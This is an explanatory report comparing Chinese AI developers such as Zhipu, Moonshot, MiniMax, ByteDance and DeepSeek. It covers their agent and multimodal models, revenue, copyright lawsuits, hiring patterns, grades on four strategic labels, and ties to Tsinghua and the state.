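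Zhipu introduced a points system when it reopened its GLM Coding Plan on 31 July (凤凰网科技, *智谱GLM Coding Plan订阅回归*, 2026). New input, stored input and output all use up points at published rates, which are lower at off-peak times and all weekend. The cheapest tier costs 118 yuan a month. Points limit the risk of charging a fixed fee for coding agents, since one customer may ask a few questions a day while another leaves an agent running all night.

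In November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4 to Coding Plan subscribers before API customers. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) describes its longer context window, which suits large programs. 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) adds that API access would follow a safety assessment and that the model was immediately available in ByteDance's Trae, Alibaba's Qoder and Tencent's WorkBuddy. All three companies train their own models, so their decision to offer GLM-5.4 as well is some evidence of Zhipu's coding ability. Moonshot tries harder to bring users into its own programs, while Zhipu is content to supply its model through other companies' tools.

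### Tencent's turn to agents

Tencent committed to agents later. In December 2025 it appointed Yao Shunyu, who had worked on agents at OpenAI, as chief AI scientist and put him in charge of its language models and the computing systems behind them. ReAct, a 2022 paper on which Yao was lead author, had a model alternate between reasoning in words and using tools, which is roughly how most agents still work. Tencent released a preview of Hy3, its first model after the reorganisation, in April 2026 and listed agent tasks among the improvements.

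Yao's appointment suggests that Tencent is serious about agents, because it gave an agent specialist control of staff and computing power. Tencent can also offer its own agents inside WeChat, but it does not rely only on its own models. WorkBuddy, for example, uses GLM-5.4. Tencent might also buy into a finished agent product. China Money Network mentions discussions about Tencent becoming Manus's largest shareholder, though nothing was settled by September. Tencent is better described as a platform company investing in agents than as an agent lab, since most of its business is in games, advertising and payments.

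### What still distinguishes Moonshot and Zhipu

Nearly every Chinese developer now claims to build agents, and some have the results to support it, so benchmark scores and training methods no longer set Moonshot and Zhipu apart. DeepSeek's own V4 report puts the model level with Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on public agent benchmarks. DeepSeek has also built a sandbox system for agent training, DeepSeek Elastic Compute. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on a similar service, cites it. Even Kuaishou, best known for video, has trained a coding model with tens of thousands of sandboxes running at once.

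The trade-offs these developers have made for agents are better evidence. When Moonshot designed K2, it tested doubling the number of attention heads, the parallel units that relate each token to earlier ones. This reduced prediction error by 0.5% to 1.2%, but going from 64 heads to 128 would have raised the computation needed to run K2 on a 128,000-token text by 83%. Moonshot chose 64 because agents work with long texts, accepting a slightly less accurate model for every other use. K3 had a similar emphasis, with six of its nine specialists for agent tasks or coding, although the specialists may not have received equal computing power.

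The evidence for calling Zhipu an agent developer comes more from its products. It demonstrated AutoGLM, an agent that operates phone apps, in October 2024, well before most of its rivals had much to show. Its API business has since overtaken its on-premise projects, and demand for coding agents drove much of that growth. If they lost the market for coding agents, Zhipu would lose many of its fastest-growing customers and Moonshot would have to find another use for most of what it sells, while Alibaba or Tencent would still have a large business.

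## Multimodal developers: MiniMax, ByteDance and StepFun

The term "multimodal" is mostly used for MiniMax, ByteDance and StepFun, which have built models that produce images, sound or video as well as models that read images. Even developers that concentrate on agents now train models to read images, because an agent that builds a web page has to look at the result. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash can both read images, but neither company is usually called multimodal.

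### How a language model reads an image

Different models usually handle understanding images and generating them, and they serve different customers. An insurer might want a model to read photographs of damaged cars, while an advertiser might want one to generate a ten-second car commercial. MiniMax's M3 takes in text, images and video but produces only text, while its H3 model generates video with sound.

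To give a language model an image, the software cuts the picture into small squares called patches. A vision encoder, a network trained on images, turns each patch into a list of numbers describing what is there. A connecting layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the software inserts them into the text where the image belongs. The model then handles them like other tokens. If the user asks about a street sign, attention can link the word "sign" to the part of the photograph that shows it.

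Images take up a lot of the context window, so developers compress them. MiniMax's M3 merges each two-by-two block of image patches into one token and processes video frames in pairs. If each patch were 14 pixels wide, a square image 896 pixels across would have 4,096 patches and take up 1,024 tokens.

A developer can add vision to a finished language model by attaching an encoder and training mainly the connection between the two. This takes little compute, but the model has already learned nearly everything it knows from text. A native multimodal model trains on text and images together from early on. MiniMax says it mixed text, images and video in M3's training "from the very first step". Moonshot uses "native" more loosely to describe Kimi K2.5, which it made by continuing to train the text-only K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images.

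### How a generator turns noise into video

A video generator of this kind starts with random numbers for the whole clip and removes the randomness in steps, instead of drawing one frame after another.

Working directly on pixels would take too much computation, so a separate network, an autoencoder, compresses the video. Based on the sizes MiniMax gives for H3, the autoencoder turns each block of 32 by 32 pixels across four frames, which holds 12,288 colour values, into one token of 96 numbers. A ten-second clip of 768 by 768 pixels at 24 frames a second comes to about 35,000 tokens, and the stereo sound adds only about 800.

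During training, the software mixes noise into compressed real clips, and the model learns to remove it. In flow matching, a common form of the method, the mixture is (1 − t)x + tε, where x is a number from the compressed clip, ε is random noise, and t runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). The model learns to predict v = ε − x, the direction from the clip towards the noise. If x is 4 and ε is −2, the mixture at t = 0.5 is 1 and the model should predict −6.

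To make a new clip, the software starts from pure noise at t = 1. The model repeatedly predicts v for every number, and each time the software moves the numbers a little in the opposite direction. In the example, moving from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4 changes the number from 1 to 1.6, closer to 4. A new clip has no correct answer to recover, so the predictions lead towards something that resembles the training clips and fits the prompt. Finally, a decoder turns the compressed numbers back into frames and sound.

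H3 first runs the prompt through Qwen3-VL-32B, an Alibaba model that reads text and images, then passes the resulting numbers to the generator at every step, alongside the unfinished video. Attention connects the words to the parts of the clip they describe. It also connects the frames to one another, which helps a character keep the same face throughout.

Many generators strengthen the prompt's effect by making each prediction twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerating the difference. If the predictions were 3 with the prompt and 2 without it, a strength of 5 would give 2 + 5 × (3 − 2) = 7. MiniMax trained the released version of H3 to produce the strengthened result in one pass, roughly halving the computation.

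Before generation begins, a separate system expands the user's request into a detailed script, which accounts for much of the quality. MiniMax's script for one ten-second spaceship scene specifies a cut at 4.5 seconds, the captain's silver-streaked hair and a mournful French horn. The company also needs careful descriptions of its training clips, and reports that its models typically process about 100,000 tokens to describe one piece of source material, then condense the result to about 4,000.

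### MiniMax's apps and revenue

MiniMax has built several kinds of model since its early days. Its first app, Glow, came out in late 2022 and let users chat with invented characters. Two similar apps followed, Talkie for users abroad and Xingye for users in China. Characters are more engaging with a face and a voice, so these apps gave MiniMax a practical reason to work on images and speech. It released its video generator, Hailuo, in 2024. In its Hong Kong listing document, MiniMax named a text model, a video model and a speech model as its leading models, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) added music.

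At first, MiniMax earned most of its revenue from consumers. Its "AI-native products", meaning its apps, brought in $21.8 million of its $30.5 million revenue in 2024 (71%) and $53.1 million of $79.0 million in 2025 (67%), according to Stock Analysis' *MiniMax Group Inc. (HKG:0100)* (2026). Reuters' *China AI Startup MiniMax Charts Global Expansion on Strong Domestic Growth* (2026) describes this income as mainly consumer subscriptions. About 73% of the 2025 total came from outside China, though 钛媒体 put the foreign share at about 60% by September 2026.

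MiniMax's revenue mix then shifted quickly away from apps. Its *Interim Results Announcement* (2026) gives revenue of $116.6 million for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. TechNode reports that sales from the API platform and business services grew eightfold to $73.9 million, or 63.4% of the total. App revenue doubled, but its share fell to little more than a third.

These figures don't show how much MiniMax earns from media. The platform sells speech and video models as well as text models, and the app figure includes MiniMax Agent, which does a lot of office work and coding. Still, language models probably drove much of the platform's growth. 钛媒体 notes that M3 was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter soon after its June release, and developers use OpenRouter mainly for text and code.

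MiniMax has kept investing in media despite being very short of computing power, which is strong evidence of a multimodal focus. Its *New Releases* lists three media models alongside the year's coding and agent models: H3, an image model built on H3, and a music model.

The company also expects the two lines of work to converge. It plans to build abilities from its M-series language models into the next H model, arguing that a generator must understand a request to carry it out well. H3 is already a step towards a more general system. MiniMax dropped its previous video model's design, despite its advantages, because it would have made it harder to train one model on many tasks, from editing a picture to matching a voice.

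### ByteDance's media models and video apps

ByteDance's Seed team makes Seedance for video and Seedream for images. Seedance 2.0, released in February 2026, takes text, images, video clips and audio as references and generates the soundtrack with the video. People can use ByteDance's generators in its creative apps, such as the video editor CapCut.

Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, has also sent users to the Doubao chatbot. Caixin also attributes Doubao's growth to its multimodal features and its links with ByteDance's cloud. In October 2025 ByteDance connected Doubao to Douyin's shopping and local services, which gives it a way to make money when a user photographs a pair of shoes and asks where to buy them.

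Douyin and TikTok also hold a huge number of short clips, with captions, sound and data on which ones people watched to the end. These should be excellent training material, although ByteDance doesn't disclose how much of it goes into Seedance. YouTube creators allege in a California lawsuit that the company also scraped millions of their videos to train its generators, which would mean its own apps didn't supply all the data it wanted.

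The multimodal label describes ByteDance's best-known models better than the company as a whole. Its cloud business had 37.5% of China's market for hosted models, which includes text models, in the first half of 2025. Because ByteDance is so rich, Seedance and the Seed Edge research programme are weaker evidence of its priorities than H3 is of MiniMax's.

### StepFun's partners and Kuaishou's Kling

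StepFun, a smaller company with state funds among its investors, supplies models to phone makers and the car industry. In February 2025, StepFun and the carmaker Geely released Step-Video-T2V, a video generator with 30 billion parameters, and Step-Audio, a speech model. The two companies have since worked together on voice assistants for cars.

These customers mostly need models that understand speech and images. A driver wants to talk without looking at a screen, and a phone assistant has to recognise the buttons in an app before it can press them. In late 2025 StepFun released GELab-Zero, a small model that reads a phone's screen and operates its apps. Most of the company's releases up to then had been multimodal, but in February 2026 it released Step 3.5 Flash, a language model for coding and agent tasks, which fits the multimodal label less well than its partners' needs do.

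Kling is a more specialised business. Kuaishou launched the video generator in June 2024 and sells it to advertisers, film-makers and amateurs. It reported Kling revenue of about 150 million, 250 million and 300 million yuan in the first three quarters of 2025. The total was nearly $100 million, more than MiniMax earned from all its products all year. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Kling has chosen banks for a share sale of more than $1 billion. A prospectus could show what each clip costs to make, which is hard to judge from revenue alone.

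The best-known independent rankings come from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Viewers choose between two unlabelled videos made from the same prompt, and the firm turns their votes into scores. In June 2025 Seedance 1.0 ranked first for both text-to-video and image-to-video. By October 2025 Kling 2.5 Turbo had taken first place in both. In August 2026 H3 ranked first for video editing and second for text-to-video, behind Google's Gemini Omni Flash (박, 2026, *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한*).

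Three Chinese companies reached the top of at least one video ranking in about fourteen months. The votes show that they can compete with Google, but with leads this short, a buyer can't predict much about which model will be best next year. The rankings also don't reflect what users pay for failed attempts, because voters judge only finished clips.

### Copyright disputes

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax in September 2025 over Hailuo, which the company had advertised as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* reports that in December the judge threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed since filing. The studios replied that, according to specialists, delivering the papers in China and Singapore could take eight to 24 months.

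The studios accuse MiniMax of copying their films to train its models and of producing videos and images that closely reproduce characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek. They also say it encouraged users to infringe. Its advertisements featured the studios' characters, and according to Offit Kurman, a law firm, it sponsored tutorials on making clips such as Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park. The studios say MiniMax kept offering the service after they sent it a letter documenting the infringement.

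MiniMax argued that American courts had no authority over it. AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* describes one of its more unusual arguments, that "MiniMax" was a brand name and not a legal entity. MiniMax also disputed that the studios had rights in the characters separate from the films, and said they had not adequately alleged infringement through training and output.

On 22 May 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the defendants' application to register "MINIMAX" as an American trademark was enough, at this stage, to connect them to the United States. The judge also found that many of the characters were distinctive enough for their own copyright protection, and that sample outputs made by the studios' lawyers supported a plausible claim.

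The ruling lets the case continue without deciding whether MiniMax broke the law. The studios want a permanent injunction and up to $150,000 for each infringed work. For 100 works, the maximum would be $15 million, about a fifth of MiniMax's 2025 revenue. An injunction could hurt more, since MiniMax earns most of its money abroad.

ByteDance's dispute with Hollywood began in February 2026, when a realistic Seedance 2.0 clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread online. Disney, Paramount and other studios sent legal demands. In response, ByteDance paused the model's worldwide release, and American senators called on the company to shut it down, as Gul recounts. In late March ByteDance began adding Seedance 2.0 to CapCut in only a few countries, including Brazil and Indonesia, with limits on using real people's faces.

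The YouTube creators' case is instead about how ByteDance obtained its training videos. In October a federal judge let the case proceed, finding it plausible that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of YouTube's technical protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.

American developers face similar claims. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the Hollywood studios are also suing the image company Midjourney, and Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* describes a case against the video company Runway over scraped YouTube videos. The risk comes from training media generators, so a Chinese company that sells only a coding model can avoid most of it.

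### The countries excluded from H3's licence

MiniMax released H3's weights on 3 August 2026, while the studios' case was under way. The licence excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. People there need a separate licence from MiniMax to run the model themselves, but they can use it through its API.

MiniMax's *Q&A About License* attributes the American exclusion to the Hollywood litigation and the other exclusions to unsettled rules for AI-generated video. MiniMax says it can filter requests on its own servers but loses control once people download and change the model. It describes the exclusion as temporary and says applicants can get a licence if they commit to suitable safeguards.

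Treating the weights and the API differently makes some sense, because a user can remove a filter from a downloaded model. But the studios sued over Hailuo, a service that MiniMax ran itself, so keeping a model on its own servers had not protected the company from a lawsuit. The exclusion also benefits MiniMax commercially by sending customers in some of the world's richest markets to its paid API, whether or not the company intended this.

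Developers complained that MiniMax had promoted H3 as an open release without making the restrictions clear beforehand. One pointed out that people in excluded countries can still download it, so the rule would mainly affect companies afraid of legal trouble. Another found that the application form required a company name, which a hobbyist might not have. Someone replied in the same discussion that applicants would get access automatically, which seems inconsistent with the careful review MiniMax describes.

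Even users outside these countries didn't get the whole system at launch. MiniMax offered the software that expands prompts and the stage that raises video to 2K resolution only through its API. The downloadable version produced video at 768p, and users had to write their own detailed scripts or pay MiniMax to do it.

### Kimi K3, MiniMax's coding models and DeepSeek

Kimi K3 has native vision, but Moonshot uses it mainly to make the model a better agent that can check a chart or find a button on a screen. The company has no video generator comparable to Hailuo or Seedance. Moonshot, Zhipu and most of their rivals have models that can read images, so calling a developer "multimodal" for that ability alone would be nearly useless for telling them apart.

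Limiting the multimodal label to companies that generate media works better, but the label then also covers Alibaba. Besides Qwen, Alibaba makes a family of video generators called Wan, and it has released several versions of Wan with open weights. MiniMax relies on an Alibaba model to interpret H3's prompts. Alibaba fits the label at least as well as StepFun does, and people call it an open-source developer mostly because Qwen's downloads are better known.

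MiniMax fits the stricter definition, but that definition no longer fully describes the company. It built M3 for coding and long agent tasks as well as for reading images and video, and its API platform now earns more than its apps. For a software company choosing a coding model, MiniMax competes directly with Moonshot and Zhipu.

DeepSeek has done much less with media, although in his July 2024 interview with 暗涌, Liang Wenfeng named multimodality as one of its three bets, along with natural language and maths and code. In January 2025 the company released Janus-Pro, which could read and generate images, but did not turn the model into a consumer product.

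The later DeepSeek-OCR tested whether a model could store a long text more compactly as a picture of the page, and found that it could recover about 97% of the words when each image token stood for up to ten text tokens. This work is closer to DeepSeek's research on long contexts than to video generation. DeepSeek has also improved image understanding in V4.1-Flash.

DeepSeek seems to have chosen not to make a video product, since it had the researchers to build a media generator and Liang had shown interest in the field. A video model would have taken chips from its language models and required a large collection of well-described clips, which ByteDance and Kuaishou, unlike DeepSeek, could start gathering from their own apps.

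## How well the four labels separate the companies

Most of the companies fit more than one label, although DeepSeek's lack of a video generator clearly distinguishes it from MiniMax. A single company could in principle fit all four, because the labels describe different things. "Open-source" refers to how a company releases its models, "research-led" to what sets its agenda, and "agent" and "multimodal" to what its models do.

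DeepSeek, a research-led lab, came close to fitting all four labels in August 2026. On the 13th it launched DeepSeek Harness, its open-source agent software. Eight days later it offered an experimental version of V4-Flash, built for Harness, that could read images. Ifeng's *突发|DeepSeek 多模态模型上新，鲸鱼终于开天眼了* (2026) presents this as a multimodal model for the agent era and notes that Harness already supported it.

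People who give each company a single label tend to base it on whatever stands out at the time. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) reports that on 31 July DeepSeek announced much better agent abilities, while MiniMax and ByteDance released video models. Anyone who knew only that day's news would have called DeepSeek an agent developer.

### What six companies were hiring for

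Job adverts allow a more systematic comparison. For *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, published with Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) collected adverts from six companies and read them for clues about products, customers and equipment. Their counts come from a snapshot on 23 June 2026. Their table shows the areas in which each company was hiring. The last row here adds up the areas.

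| Area | DeepSeek | Moonshot | MiniMax | Zhipu | ByteDance (Seed) | Alibaba (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and coding agents | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Role-play and companions | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robotics | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI for science | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cars | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Image and video generation | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
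| Voice and speech | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI hardware and wearables | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Number of areas | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The two platform companies hire in nearly every area. Wu and colleagues think this is because these companies already have suppliers for physical products and can afford more speculative research, while start-ups have to concentrate on software. DeepSeek and Moonshot fit that explanation well, but Zhipu fits it less well because it hires in only one area fewer than ByteDance. However, a "yes" can stand for very few adverts. Zhipu had only two for robotics, both in X-Lab, its exploratory research unit.

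The job adverts in the table match the four labels only loosely. Moonshot was hiring for image or video generation, although it sells no video generator. DeepSeek, supposedly the purest research lab, was hiring someone to work on role-play. MiniMax advertised no coding jobs in the month it released M3, a model built partly for coding.

Epoch AI warns in a note to the study that a company with no advert in an area may still be working on it. MiniMax, for example, probably already had a coding team. Companies also recruit privately, as MiniMax and Moonshot later did for robotics specialists, so their blanks in the robotics row are weak evidence that they weren't working on robotics.

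A single day's adverts can also go out of date quickly. In March, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) counted 17 new DeepSeek adverts, several of them for agent specialists. By 23 June the company had 47 adverts online. Its big recruitment drive for Harness came only in September, when DeepSeek would have looked much more like an agent company than in June.

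Wu and colleagues also compared job adverts for finding customers at Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot. Most of Zhipu's were for business sales, and some named government institutions and state-owned companies in energy and finance as target customers. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted marketing staff. The researchers link this difference to revenue in 2024 and 2025, when MiniMax earned most of its money from consumers and Zhipu earned most of its money from on-premise projects.

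That explanation was already out of date for MiniMax, which by then earned more from its API platform than from its apps. Moonshot also earns mostly from its API. Programmers can sign up for an API without meeting a salesperson, but a state-owned bank probably expects meetings and a contract. The adverts may therefore reflect whether a company relies on self-service or negotiated sales, rather than whether it sells to consumers or businesses.

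The study leaves the other three companies out of this comparison because their sales staff may work elsewhere. ByteDance and Alibaba can sell their models through their parent companies. Epoch AI had the same problem in an earlier study of American labs, since Google's existing sales organisation sells Google DeepMind's models. One of DeepSeek's 47 posts, about 2%, was in sales. That fits a research-led company, but it would also fit one backed by a hedge fund whose customers sign up by themselves.

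Required experience is more useful for comparing countries than for sorting the six companies. The Chinese companies asked for 1.6 years on average, against 5.5 at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The Chinese figure is low partly because Wu and colleagues counted campus recruitment as requiring no experience. Among job adverts that gave a number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years.

### The labels company by company

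The next table grades seven companies on each label. A company is strong on "open-source" if it regularly releases its best models openly with few restrictions, and on "research-led" if it usually puts research ahead of products when the two compete. It is strong on "agent" if it designs its main models around long tasks or depends on customers who run agents. It is strong on "multimodal" if it regularly makes models that generate images, sound or video, rather than only models that read images.

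| Company | Open-source | Research-led | Agent | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Strong: MIT licence for V4-Pro | Strong: few products, detailed papers | Partial: Harness dates only from August 2026 | Absent: sells no media generator |
| Alibaba | Partial: opened one flagship, kept the next closed | Absent: business aims shape its releases | Partial: Qoder and QwenWork, within a much larger business | Strong: Wan video generators |
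| Moonshot | Partial: opens flagships but restricts large hosts | Partial: original research, quickly turned into products | Strong: designs models for long tasks | Absent: sells no media generator |
| Zhipu | Partial: mixes MIT, restricted and closed models | Partial: X-Lab, beside a fast-growing coding business | Strong: depends on demand for coding agents | Partial: GLM-Image, a sideline |
| MiniMax | Partial: publishes weights but limits commercial use | Absent: little sign that research outranks products | Partial: M3 and M4, alongside media models | Strong: video, speech and music |
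| ByteDance | Absent: keeps its main models closed | Partial: Seed Edge, within an app business | Partial: Trae and the Doubao agent | Strong: Seedance and Seedream |
| StepFun | Partial: opens many media models, with a shorter record in language models | Absent: builds largely for phone and car makers | Partial: GELab-Zero and Step 3.5 Flash | Strong: speech, image and video |

Some of these grades rest on recent changes. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba kept its November flagship closed, three months after releasing Qwen3.8-Max with open weights. *Алibaба представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) says that smaller, downloadable versions should follow. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* notes that Zhipu had already kept GLM-5-Turbo closed in the spring.

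The research grades are the most open to dispute. Alibaba and DeepSeek both say that their main goal is artificial general intelligence, so their stated goals don't distinguish them. AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* reports that Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, left after clashing with the company's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who wanted to push commercialisation. That suggests business aims won at Alibaba. DeepSeek's grade has some support from its competitors. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* reports that researchers at rival labs said they particularly respected DeepSeek's research taste.

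Six of the seven companies have a strong mark for their usual label. The exception is Alibaba, which people usually call an open-source developer but which has a strong mark only for multimodal models.

The four labels are much less useful for telling the companies apart. Half of the 28 grades are partial, and Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun have the same four grades even though their businesses differ. Alibaba is a conglomerate with a huge cloud business, MiniMax sells media tools and coding models mostly abroad, and StepFun supplies phone and car makers. A stricter or more lenient grader might separate them. For example, MiniMax could reasonably get a strong grade for agents, but it would then look more like Zhipu.

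DeepSeek's mark for agents may need to change soonest. On 31 October its Harness team described a "Super-Agent" in which a router assigns tasks to several workers and tracks the results, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* (2026). The public version is only a research prototype, but Amplifying, a site that tracks AI agents, relays DeepSeek's figure of 1.54 million daily Harness users by early November. If that use lasts, DeepSeek would have a strong mark for three of the four labels.

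### Other ways to sort the companies

*中国最敢烧钱的4个男人，开始正面交锋* (刘, 2026) separates the companies by what their founders believe. Liang Wenfeng values originality, Zhipu's leaders want to raise the limit of what a model can do, MiniMax's Yan Junjie trusts good organisation over individual genius, and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin sees models as a new way for people to reach the world. These beliefs are poor predictors of what a company will do, since a founder who values originality could build almost anything.

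Whether a company sells at home or abroad is easier to check than which of the four labels fits it. It also predicts where the company hires and, to some extent, which courts hear its cases. MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad, was advertising 16 jobs in San Francisco and others in cities from Dubai to Tokyo. Zhipu earned only 9.8% of its 2025 revenue abroad, although it was advertising for someone to win large American customers.

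The market a company targets is a weaker guide to its style or products. Interconnected (2026), which reports on visits to most of the leading labs, describes some as having a Silicon Valley manner and others as greeting visitors with a showroom designed to suit officials and state-company executives. Labs of both kinds wanted foreign customers, including one with a showroom that was selling AI to a large chicken and egg farm in a developing country.

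Sorting the companies by customer works well only while their customers stay the same. Wallstreetcn's *海外研究员眼中的中国AI* relays a June 2026 report that compares Zhipu to Palantir, which sells data software to governments and large firms; MiniMax to Character AI, which makes companion chatbots; and ByteDance's Doubao to ChatGPT. But by then both Zhipu and MiniMax had moved towards API sales.

未尽研究 instead looks at where three start-ups put their computing power. Moonshot bet on a larger first stage of training for Kimi K3, while Zhipu improved on GLM-5.2 by doing more reinforcement learning on the same base model. DeepSeek tries to use its hardware more efficiently. This comparison comes close to what strategic focus means, and it separates Moonshot from Zhipu, which the "agent" label does not. But it covers only one generation of models and leaves out most of the companies.

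The division between platform companies and start-ups predicts the most. The two groups do not overlap in the range of areas in which the six companies hire. The division also predicts how urgently a company needs its models to earn money. 未尽研究 points out that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have no mature business to pay for their computing, whereas Tencent and Alibaba together invested about 120 billion yuan in AI in a single quarter. Two of the six "tiger" start-ups gave up on frontier models, while the large platform companies kept developing them.

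The gap may be narrowing. Alibaba planned to raise HK$80 billion by selling new shares, partly to pay for AI, so even a platform company can need outside money. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot were all advertising for people to build or run their own data centres, which used to be the business of companies like Alibaba and ByteDance.

Platform status is a bad predictor of openness, though. ByteDance keeps its best models closed, Meituan and Xiaomi release theirs, and Alibaba has done both in one year. Model size isn't a reliable predictor either. In the spring, Interconnected described an emerging threshold of one trillion parameters, above which labs that needed revenue would keep their models closed. Moonshot then released K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, with licence terms that protected its sales.

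How a company expects to profit from a model is a better guide than its label to how openly it will release that model. Interconnects explains that companies like Meituan and Ant want a strong general model as a base for their own products. They can publish it, learn from outside developers and keep the versions adapted to their products private. ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu sell access to their models, so they have more reason to keep them closed or restrict large hosts. DeepSeek does not fit this pattern, because it also sells access but puts no such limits on V4-Pro.

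## Ties to universities and the state

People also often sort Chinese AI developers by ownership, usually with the label "state-backed", which is even looser than the four labels for strategic focus. They use it for a start-up with a city fund among its shareholders, for a company that sells software to government offices, and sometimes for any company whose founders came from a public university. These ties give the state very different powers over a company, and some give it almost none.

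### The kinds of tie

| Tie | What it consists of | Example | Influence it can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| University spin-off | A research group's people and technology become a company | Zhipu and Tsinghua University | Strong while the same people work for both |
| Founders' alma mater | The founders studied there | Moonshot and Tsinghua | Personal contacts |
| Joint laboratory | Company and university staff share projects | ByteDance and Tsinghua | Limited to the shared projects |
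| Campus recruitment | The company hires new graduates | DeepSeek | Very little |
| Public research institute | A government-funded body trains researchers and releases models | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Shapes early careers and research topics |
| Minority state investment | A state fund or state-owned company buys shares | DeepSeek, Zhipu, StepFun | Depends on votes and contract terms |
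| State customers | Public bodies buy the product | Zhipu | Grows with their share of revenue |
| Local subsidy | A city pays part of the company's costs | Shanghai's computing vouchers | Depends on the conditions |
| Legal duties | Rules on content, data and security | Every developer | Compulsory, whoever owns the company |

Zhipu has nearly all of these ties, so it comes up more than most developers in arguments about state influence.

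### Tsinghua and its former students

Zhipu grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group, a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua that had built a search engine for academic papers. Tang Jie, a professor in the group, helped found the company in 2019 and kept his university post. Digitimes described him in 2025 as director of a foundation model research centre at Tsinghua. The GLM-4.5 report lists the company and the university as joint authors. Zhipu's December 2025 listing announcement names Li Juanzi, another Tsinghua professor, as a non-executive director.

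The founders' group controlled 36.96% of Zhipu's votes in April 2025, according to Digitimes, although Tang's direct stake was only 7.41%. The laboratory's former members therefore had strong influence over the company. That does not give the university the same influence, because professors who own shares vote on their own behalf.

Moonshot's tie to Tsinghua is looser. Yang Zhilin studied computer science at the university, where Tang taught him, and then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. His co-founders Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin are also Tsinghua graduates. Moonshot now competes with Tang's company for customers who run coding agents, despite their shared ties to the university, but it still works with Tsinghua researchers. It developed Mooncake, the system that serves Kimi to users, with a Tsinghua laboratory, and the kvcache-ai group that helped it release AgentENV came from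 the same laboratory.

ByteDance's Seed team runs a joint laboratory with Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. In 2025 the laboratory published DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method for reasoning models, along with the code and data.

Many of the industry's leaders also attended the Yao Class, an elite undergraduate programme that the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao started at Tsinghua in 2005. Its graduates include Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, and Yin Qi, who became StepFun's chairman in January 2026. The newsletter Tech Buzz China mapped the people behind China's labs and counted 27 links to Tsinghua, more than to the next three universities combined. It chose which researchers to track, so the count covers prominent people rather than the whole workforce.

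The most common foreign link on the map is Microsoft Research Asia, which is American-owned but based in Beijing and staffed largely by Chinese researchers. People also move between the companies. Former DeepSeek researchers now lead work at ByteDance's Seed and Xiaomi's MiMo.

### DeepSeek's home-trained researchers

DeepSeek has no parent university. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. He told the Chinese media outlet 暗涌 (Waves) in 2024 that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had returned from abroad.

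Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, tested how home-grown DeepSeek's staff is. They searched OpenAlex, a free research catalogue that records the institution each author gives on each paper, for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They found profiles for 211 people and institutions for 201 of them. In June 2026 they published an update through the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, which added the V3.2 and V4 papers.

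| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

In both years, the catalogue listed no work or study outside China for more than half of the researchers. Of the 49 researchers in the first study with an American link, most had it for only a year. In the update, 70.3% of those who had moved between countries ended up in China. Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States has two problems: it trains researchers who then leave, and China produces many others without American help.

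Tsinghua is less prominent in the first study than on Tech Buzz China's map. It accounted for 16 authors, behind Peking University with 21 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 53. The academy's total covers 153 affiliated institutions, so comparing it with a single university is a little unfair.

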